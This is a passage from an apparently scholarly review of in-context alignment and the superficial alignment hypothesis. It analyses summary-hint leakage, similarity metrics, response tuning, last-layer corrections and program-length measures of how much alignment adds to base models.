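| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.94 | 4.72 | 4.78 | 4.47 |

Summaries scored clearly higher than nearest-neighbour examples on similarity, but no higher on helpfulness on either dataset. The closest comparison is with the prompt that contains the same three teacher answers but no summaries. Adding the summaries left the LIMA average almost unchanged and raised the average on ConflictingQA's disputed questions by 0.13, about half of which came from engagement and factuality scores.

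Lake and colleagues write that higher similarity to the chat model also led to better quality. Their scores support this until the teacher's answers replace the human-written ones. After that, similarity on LIMA rises by another 0.05, but quality doesn't improve. The student could apparently already produce good points of its own, and the summary changed which ones it produced.

The summaries, which contained the main points but not the explanations, also didn't make the student as thorough as the teacher. On LIMA, the student scored 4.10 for depth with summaries and 4.04 without them, while Llama 2 Chat scored 4.72.

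This test is weaker than the comparison with a second chat model. The LIMA set has only 50 questions, several scores are close to the maximum of 5, and a difference of 0.1 between two prompts may be noise. The test still makes it harder to defend the summaries by arguing that they brought out a further skill that the demonstrations had not.

### Best answers against average answers

The headline result for Llama 2 on LIMA compares the student's best of five answers (0.33) with the teacher's average (0.34). When both scores are averages, the student scores 0.28 against the teacher's 0.34 on LIMA, and 0.25 against 0.36 on ConflictingQA.

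Taking the base model's best answer is a suitable way to test whether it can sometimes answer like its teacher, but the teacher's score should then also use its best matches with itself. One of Lake and colleagues' charts plots these matches, but the text uses only the teacher's average.

We can estimate the missing score for the best of five fresh teacher answers. In the appendix, the two least similar of the teacher's five answers had an average similarity of 0.28 on both datasets. If the similarities follow a bell curve around their average, the best of five fresh answers would score about 0.38 on LIMA and 0.42 on ConflictingQA. The Llama 2 student's best answers scored 0.33 and 0.31. These estimates are rough because the pairs aren't independent, but they put the student clearly below the teacher on LIMA, where the two had seemed nearly tied.

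For Mistral on LIMA, the same estimate for the teacher is 0.33, and the student's best score was 0.35. The student therefore still scores above the teacher in this fairer comparison, but Llama 2's near match no longer holds.

The student still gains a lot on average. On LIMA, the complete summary prompt closed 76% of the gap between the zero-shot average and the teacher's self-similarity, and the teacher's answers without summaries closed 60%. On ConflictingQA, the figures were 66% and 56%.

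### How length limits the score

Lexical similarity is also limited when one answer is much shorter than the other. If the shorter answer has *a* distinct stems and the longer one has *b*, they can share at most *a* stems, so their similarity is at most *a*/*b*.

Llama 2's zero-shot answer to the question about Pluto was "Pluto is NOT a planet." After the program removes common words, two stems remain, "pluto" and "planet". Llama 2 Chat's answer has about 85 stems, by a hand count, so the highest possible similarity is 2/85, or 0.02, which is what the answer scored. On this measure, Llama 2's answer looks like a complete failure of imitation, even though both stems appear in Llama 2 Chat's answer and the two answers reach the same conclusion.

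The ceiling matters most on ConflictingQA, where zero-shot answers averaged 35 words and the teacher's 412. To see how much length alone could do, assume that answers of 35, 203 and 412 words have 15, 70 and 130 distinct stems, and that half of the student's stems always appear in the teacher's answer. The similarity of the 35-word answer is then

7.5 / (15 + 130 − 7.5) = 0.05,

and that of the 203-word answer is

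35 / (70 + 130 − 35) = 0.21.

The student's average similarity rose from 0.04 with the zero-shot prompt to 0.20 with human answers. The stem counts are assumptions, but they show that almost all of this rise could occur even if the student's word choice in each sentence became no more like the teacher's.

The rise still matters. Someone who asks whether Pluto is a planet probably wants more than five words, and getting a base model to write a full, relevant answer is much of the purpose of in-context alignment. But given the calculation, the increase shouldn't count as evidence that the student picked up the teacher's particular content or phrasing.

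Two percentages would be more informative than one similarity score: the share of the student's stems that occur in the teacher's answer, and the share of the teacher's stems that occur in the student's. The short Pluto answer scores 100% on the first and about 2% on the second, as an accurate but very incomplete answer should.

### The summary scored by itself

A summary contains many of the teacher's words even without quotations. One control is to leave out the student and measure how similar the summary is to the teacher's answer. Lake and colleagues report no such score, but their prompt includes three summaries with the answers they came from, so we can count the word stems they share by hand.

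| Question | Stems in the summary | Stems in the answer | Shared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a friend | 33 | 99 | 26 | 0.25 |
| Interrogating a suspect | 39 | 172 | 36 | 0.21 |
| Renewable energy | 45 | 116 | 34 | 0.27 |

A program might split or stem a few words differently, but not enough to change the conclusion. The average similarity between the summary and the teacher's answer is 0.24, the same as the Llama 2 student's average on LIMA with the teacher's answers and no summary. On this measure, a two- or three-sentence summary is about as similar to the teacher's answer as a full 400-word answer by a student that wasn't given the summary. About four fifths of the summary's stems also occur in the teacher's answer.

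The gain in average similarity, from 0.24 to 0.28, is small by comparison. If the student's answer has 130 stems and the teacher's has 160, they share about 56 stems at a similarity of 0.24 and about 63 at 0.28, so seven more shared stems would account for the entire gain. Each summary in the table supplied at least 26 of the teacher's stems, although the student would have used many of them anyway.

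These are only three examples, all of them demonstrations rather than test questions. But GPT-4 wrote the test summaries under the same instructions, so those summaries probably overlap with the teacher's answers about as much. This overlap would be easy to measure for all 484 test questions.

### What a hint can fairly show

Lake and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the charge of leakage. They describe the summaries as "lower-resolution semantic hints", which are less detailed than the answers themselves. In the renewable-energy example, 82 of the 116 word stems in the teacher's answer don't appear in the summary, so to match the answer, the student has to get the rest from what the base model already knows.

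They were also open about what the prompt contains. On their conference poster, Lake and colleagues label the strongest prompt simply "Oracle".

For Llama 2, most of the rise also came without the hint. For Mistral, this is true only of the average scores, where the summaries accounted for 40% of the rise on both datasets. General demonstrations and the teacher's answers to other questions produced the rest of the rise.

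Whether the hints are fair depends on the claim they have to support. They can fairly be used to show that a base model is able to write an answer like the chat model's, because a hint helps find that answer among the many the model could write. Someone who can explain tidal power after hearing it mentioned already knew about it. But a hint that chooses what to say can't support the claim that alignment adds nothing to that choice. Lake and colleagues found that alignment mainly selects which points belong in an answer and combines them in one reply.

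Even the weaker claim requires a limit on the hint's size. If the prompt contained the teacher's full answer, almost any base model could reproduce it, and we would learn nothing about what the model can do. The controls should measure how much the base model adds to the hint.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Three more changes to the prompt would help. The table uses the best-of-five scores for Llama 2 on LIMA. The student scored 0.28 there with the teacher's answers alone and 0.33 with summaries.

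| Change to the prompt | Result expected if the summary leaks content | Result expected if the prompt teaches a way of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the summary and remove the demonstrations | Similarity stays well above the zero-shot score | Similarity falls to about the zero-shot score |
| Use a summary of another chat model's answer to the same question | The student moves towards the other model | The student stays about as close to its teacher |
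| Use a summary of the teacher's answer to a different question | Similarity falls to about 0.28 or lower | Similarity stays near 0.33 |

Without demonstrations, a base model may not expand the summary into a full answer. A low score would show that the model needs the demonstrations to use the summary, while a high score would show that the summary is mostly sufficient by itself. An intermediate score seems most likely, because the summary supplies content and the demonstrations show how to turn it into an answer.

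The result from a shuffled summary, taken from a different question, is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that mismatched answers can make a base model perform worse than having no demonstrations, and a summary about parrots might similarly worsen an answer about time management. A score well below 0.28 would show that irrelevant material does harm, but not whether relevant material leaks. If the score stayed near 0.33, the summary's content would be very unlikely to explain the gain.

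The most informative change is to replace the hint with a summary of another model's answer, because this keeps the question, the format and the approximate length of the hint the same. If a Llama 2 student given a summary of Mistral Instruct's answer became more similar to Mistral Instruct, the hint would have determined which model it imitated. The two chat models make many of the same points, so the experimenter should score the student's similarity to each and compare the scores.

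Summaries might also help simply by making the base model plan its answer. One way to test this is to have the model write its own summary of a possible answer and then expand it. Any improvement would have to come from planning, since the prompt would contain nothing from the teacher about the test question.

### Demonstrations can prime content too

Leaving out the summary doesn't remove all leakage, because demonstrations can influence what a base model talks about even when they contain no facts about the question. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) came across this effect in *The Grounding Gap* while comparing how people and language models describe abstract words.

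Chlapanis and colleagues gave models a noun, such as "justice", and asked them to list four things that came to mind. Another model then classified each response as something one can sense, an emotion or other internal state, a social situation, or a mere verbal association. When the prompt had only one example, more than half of the base models' outputs had the wrong form, so the researchers used three. One example paired "stability" with "balance, rock, foundation, calm".

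When the two added examples were chosen to emphasise one category, the base models' responses shifted towards that category by about 6 to 8 percentage points, and the instruction-tuned versions' responses by about 3 to 4. None of the examples described the word that the model had to answer about, so they leaked a preference for a certain kind of content.

With randomly chosen examples, 23.9% of responses from the base version of Gemma 3 4B concerned internal states, compared with 17.1% from its tuned version in the same format. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 22.5% and 17.6%. These differences of 6.8 and 4.9 percentage points are about as large as the effect of picking different examples, so Chlapanis and colleagues do not treat their comparison as a clean test of what tuning does.

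The task is very different from chat, and the evidence comes from only two fairly small models. But a similar effect could easily occur in an assistant prompt. Two of URIAL's three questions concern crime, so a base model might add legal or ethical warnings to unrelated answers. A judge might mistake these warnings for a chat model's caution, and they would share words with a cautious teacher's answers. Repeating a test with demonstrations on other subjects is a sensible check. Lin and colleagues did this by swapping URIAL's three examples, and Mistral's score was almost the same.

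### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Before most of the work on in-context alignment appeared, researchers had seen a model pick up a chat model's style without its accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using training sets of up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

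Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues then measured how closely the model's style matched ChatGPT's, and included a second ChatGPT answer to each question for comparison.

| Measure | Base model | Imitation model | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
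| Ends with a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column allows a like-for-like comparison of one answer with another, unlike the headline figure in Lake and colleagues' study. By this standard, the imitation model had learned ChatGPT's tone fully and its layout almost fully.

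The imitation model's knowledge hadn't improved. On Natural Questions, it scored 15, while the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. When asked a question about machine learning, it gave an introduction, a bulleted list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was entirely wrong. The crowd workers, who had no special expertise, could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

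The drop from 20 to 15 may exaggerate the loss. The benchmark requires a short, exact answer, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that training on conversations conflicts with this kind of test. When they tuned the same model on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, it scored 27. So a student could gain accuracy on a narrow task if its training examples closely resembled the test. As with in-domain demonstrations, the examples could have supplied relevant facts, the expected form of an answer, or both.

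Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better base models would help more than further imitation. Later work on distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher's outputs, suggests that was too pessimistic about imitation, at least when the outputs contain detailed reasoning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation can work better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The distilled model often tried an approach, expressed doubt and went back to an earlier step. These habits have a recognisable style, but they can also help a model find the right answer.

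Student models sometimes copy the style of a teacher's reasoning without learning to reason the same way. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeated themselves or kept reconsidering their work, and so never gave a final answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that small students often reached a correct answer through incorrect reasoning, in 25.7%, 32.7% and 71.5% of cases on three datasets. On one of these datasets, students trained on incorrect reasoning gave the most correct final answers. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned the teacher's reasoning.

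Putting less weight on the teacher's form can help. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the core of the teacher's reasoning without copying its formatting word for word. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method reduced the share of solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning from 26% to 11% on a set of olympiad problems and from 20% to 7% on MATH, according to a GPT-5.4 mini judge.

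Wording and structure can affect how well a student model learns from a text. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrote a teacher model's reasoning to keep the same information for human readers, but student models learned less well from the new version. Similarly, changing only the "style" of a demonstration may change how much a base model can learn from its content, even if every fact stays in place.

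## How little has to change for a base model to act as an assistant

Besides prompting, researchers have made base models behave like assistants by adding a few hand-written rules for choosing tokens, by training on answers alone, and by changing only a model's last layer. The less such a method adds, the more of the assistant's behaviour the base model must already contain. The same reasoning helps compare prompts, such as the fixed URIAL prompt and the summary hints that Lake and colleagues supplied for each question.

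### Three rules for choosing the next token

Lin and colleagues found that a base model's top-ranked token matches the chat model's at most positions, but this agreement doesn't measure how hard the remaining changes are to make. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which of the others to change, and to what, could be very difficult.

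They tried to make the changes with three simple rules, which fit in about 20 lines of code. The rules give every token w a score r, which depends at most on the answer so far, and combine it with the base model's own probability:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × exp(r(w, x)) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. The last column of the table shows how much each score changes a token's probability relative to a token the rules don't affect.

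| Token | Score | Effect on relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| The token that ends the answer | Rises steadily from 0 to 15 over 250 tokens | 400 times higher after 100 tokens, 3.3 million times after 250 |
| Any token already in the answer | −1.5 | 4.5 times lower |
| Angle brackets and vertical bars | −4 | 55 times lower |
| "I", "We", "What" and "should" | −3 to −6 | 20 to 400 times lower |
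| List and heading symbols, line breaks, exclamation marks | +1 | 2.7 times higher |

The first two rows are one rule each, and the remaining rows make up the third rule, which changes 15 tokens by the same amount at every position. In a web article on *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt explains that base models tend to go on and on, often writing a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it. They also repeat the prompt's formatting, with its angle brackets and bars, or produce stock phrases such as "I don't know".

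To test the rules, Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's 1,030 examples and had a language model compare the tuned model's answers with the base model's, correcting for length. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The base model's win rate was 2.4% on its own and 24.4% with all three rules. Removing only the rule for ending lowered it to 10.4%, removing only the penalty on used tokens lowered it to 14.3%, and removing only the 15 fixed changes lowered it to 16.3%.

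The rules contain no facts or sample answers, so they can't have leaked any content. Two of them act much like ordinary decoding settings, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a repetition penalty alone could improve a base model's answers. However, the answers were often poor. When asked how US states got their names, the model wrote about the country's size and its first European settlers. The comparison was also only with a LIMA-tuned model, and Llama 2 Chat would have been harder to beat. The rules got the base model to write in the form of an answer and then stop, which is a large part of the difference between a base model and an assistant, but they improved the quality of its answers much less.

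### Training on answers without questions

In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on LIMA's answers after deleting the questions. This method, called response tuning, can teach a model what answers look like but not which question each one belongs to. Llama 2 7B nevertheless won 43.3% of comparisons with the version tuned on both questions and answers. OLMo 7B, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in its pre-training, won 43.7%, up from 4.7% without tuning.

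Some of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, which might indirectly teach the connection between questions and answers. After GPT-4 identified 99 such answers and rewrote them without the restatement, OLMo's win rate hardly changed, at 43.3%. The words "user" and "assistant" in the prompt's markers weren't responsible either, because Llama 2 still won 41.8% of comparisons when "A" and "B" replaced them.

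A base model can evidently match answers to instructions already. Using pairs of instructions from another dataset, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether a model gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to the other instruction. Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after it. The untuned model fails to answer because it gives a still higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question. A prompt therefore only has to make answers in general more likely, since the model already tends to favor the suitable one.

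Tuning a base model on one narrow kind of answer can be enough to make it act as an assistant. Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons when tuned only on poems and 23.7% when tuned only on school mathematics. When asked for something else, these models mostly wrote ordinary prose, though the mathematics model still tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number. The exception was the model tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with a list of moves and won only 2.1% of comparisons.

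In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) repeated response tuning on newer models, training them on answers without the questions. People judged about 90% of the answers by the response-tuned Gemma 2 9B acceptable, averaged over three training sets. The model won 40% of direct comparisons with versions tuned on question-answer pairs. Leaving out the questions hurt performance more when a request had several precise conditions. Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of such conditions after response tuning and 77% after ordinary instruction tuning.

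An and colleagues found that demonstrations without questions also work in a prompt, in line with Zhao and colleagues' results for URIAL. Questions restated in the answers could explain the prompt result. The LIMA test makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because tuning on a thousand answers is too different from putting three in a prompt.

### Changing only the last layer

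A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far into a vector h, and the last layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W to give each possible next token a score. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) kept the base model's earlier layers as they were and added a correction, ΔW, to the last one:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

Chen and colleagues trained the correction to match the chat model's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. It can change which token the base model picks, but it can't change how the earlier layers process the text. They call whatever the correction can learn "superficial knowledge", and everything else that alignment adds "deep knowledge".

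The table shows the results for Llama 2. The toxicity score comes from an automatic classifier, and "harmful" is the share of answers to dangerous requests that got GPT's highest harmfulness rating. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and an answer counts only if it is both true and informative.

| Model | GSM8K mathematics | Toxicity | Harmful | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
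| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| 7B with corrected last layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B with URIAL | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
| 13B with corrected last layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| 13B Chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The correction reproduced all of the chat models' gains in safety and detoxification. Across the two sizes, it recovered 58% of their gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. In Mistral 7B, it recovered only about a quarter of the gain in mathematics, but about three quarters of the gain on TruthfulQA.

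One problem shows where the correction stopped helping. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the corrected layer, it opened with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. Even given all of the chat model's working, the base model would have chosen 8 instead of 6 as the first digit of the total. Lin and colleagues' token comparison would count that digit as one changed token, the same as a greeting or a list marker, although the whole answer depends on it.

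Another version of the correction takes the base model's highest token scores as its input, so it can be moved between models. Trained on the 7B models and applied to the 13B base model, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%. The same correction raised the 7B model's accuracy by less, from 3.7% to 11.1%, so it probably relied on abilities each base model already had.

Chen and colleagues trained the correction on about 3,000 questions from the same four benchmarks they used for testing, though not on the test questions. URIAL was not adapted to these benchmarks, so its lower scores are weak evidence of how well a prompt written for them could do. Changing the last layer is also not a small change, since that layer has about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B. The experiment limits where in the network the change happens, without directly limiting how much information the change contains.

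### A change can be deep and still be tiny

Alignment may need to add little to a model to narrow the gap in mathematics, though the evidence comes from a model that had already had instruction tuning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, to train 13 numbers (26 bytes) that together adjust the weights throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it only to 83%.

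The starting figure is uncertain, since another comparison in the paper puts the untrained model at 88.2%. But on six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have met similar problems in pre-training, which would make a small change more effective. A base model would also have to learn to answer in the first place. Still, the result weakens the link between how deep a change is and how many weights it alters. A correction to 131 million weights in the last layer left a large gap in mathematics, while 13 numbers that acted on the whole network closed much of a similar gap.

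*Represented but misread* gives some evidence that, from the middle layers onward, post-training acts at the positions after a text, where the model prepares its answer, rather than at the positions of the text itself. In some models, however, post-training reduced the information that reached the point where the answer begins, so it can also make a model worse at using the text.

### The shortest program that does the job

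To compare prompts, training examples and weight changes, one needs a common unit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the length of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The program's length excludes the pre-trained model but includes everything else needed for the task. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a short program is enough for many hard tasks once a pre-trained model is available.

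Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that reaches the required score gives an upper bound. Such a program can store a prompt to put before each question, training examples to tune the model on before answering, or finished changes to the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the Python script together with its stored material, but left out public software libraries.

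They measure the length of prompts and examples after compression. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Text that the model could largely have predicted takes few bits, so length measures how much information the program adds to what the model could already predict.

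The table gives some of their upper bounds, converted to kilobytes, for models after the main stage of pre-training. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

| Model and task | Performance | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 72.2% | 0.54 KB |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 78.4% | about 151 KB |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 34.4 BLEU | 0.50 KB |
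| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K (best result) | 67.6% | 625 KB |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval (best result) | 68.5% | 3,125 KB |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K (best result) | 58.4% | about 6.2 million KB |

The first figure includes the script, which takes up at least 0.35 KB, so the material that raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% was at most about 190 bytes. Without help, none of the three models in the study got more than 29.6% of these problems right.

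Pre-training made these results possible. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program. After post-training, the models reached roughly their best scores with very short programs, and programs longer than 1.25 KB hardly helped. Post-training also raised the scores, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Part of this gain came from training on similar problems, because the post-training data included material from both benchmarks' training sets.

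Prompts gave the shortest programs but only modest gains. Training examples did better at medium lengths, and the longest programs used stored weight changes. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that URIAL didn't help Llama 2 on IFEval. A thousand tokens may be plenty to make a model talk like an assistant, but getting it to obey exact conditions reliably seems to take far more information, at least with the methods tried so far.

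Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested training only the last layer. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than others they had found, so they see no reason to equate superficial knowledge with what a last layer can learn. Their own measure sets no cutoff for how short a program must be to count as superficial, though half a kilobyte is surely short enough and 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of SmolLM3, is surely too long.

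### A fixed prompt and a new hint for every question

Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't discuss summary hints, but their definition distinguishes such hints from a prompt like URIAL. A program has to exist before any question is asked, and its score is an average over all the questions that might be asked. URIAL meets this requirement because it is a single 1,011-token text used for every question, whereas nobody can write a summary hint until the teacher has answered the question.

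For the 50 LIMA questions in Lake and colleagues' study, we assume that each summary has 80 tokens. This is a low estimate, since the three summaries printed in the paper have 56, 71 and 80 words, and a word often takes more than one token. The last column uses the 434 questions of ConflictingQA.

| Tokens supplied | 1 question | 50 questions | 434 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, in total | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,011 |
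| Fixed prompt, per question | 1,011 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Summaries, in total | 80 | 4,000 | 34,720 |
| Prompt and summaries, per question | 1,091 | 100 | 82 |

By the thirteenth question, the summaries have supplied more text than the prompt. With more questions, the fixed prompt's share per question shrinks towards zero, while the summaries' share stays at 80. (Lake and colleagues' actual prompt was longer than URIAL, because it contained the teacher's long answers as demonstrations, but that part is also a one-time cost.)

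A hint's token count overstates how much information it gives the model. If a question has one obvious answer, the base model can predict most of the summary, so the summary carries few bits. The hint matters most when a question has many good answers, and Lake and colleagues deliberately chose questions of that kind. A list of time-management tips could include dozens of things, and the summary specifies which ones the teacher picked. Even if compression brought a summary down to two bits per token, it would still hold 160 bits, and ten bits are enough to pick one answer out of 1,024.

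By the same measure, other forms of help in that study were small. Using the teacher's answer to pick the best of the student's five answers adds at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits per question. Choosing three of the 49 other LIMA questions by their similarity to the teacher's answer adds at most 17 bits, counting their order.

Retrieval is a less clear-cut case. Han's program picks its demonstrations from a pool that exists before the questions arrive, without using the answers to those questions. The pool has to be assembled only once, but the system needs it even if the resulting prompts are short. About 11 random examples fitted into 3,000 tokens, so the pool's 9,716 examples come to roughly 2.7 million tokens, more than 2,600 times the length of URIAL.

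On LIMA, the summaries raised Llama 2 7B's best-of-five similarity by 0.05, but this took about 4,000 tokens of text describing the answers that the student had to match. This gain is therefore weaker evidence of what the base model had already learned than the gains from demonstrations that stayed the same for all 50 questions.

A fixed prompt is good evidence only if it also works on new questions. Somebody could put all 50 summaries into one prompt of about 5,000 tokens and use it unchanged for every question. That prompt would be useless for a fifty-first question, whereas URIAL would work as well as before. An experimenter can check for this by writing the prompt before drawing a large number of new questions.
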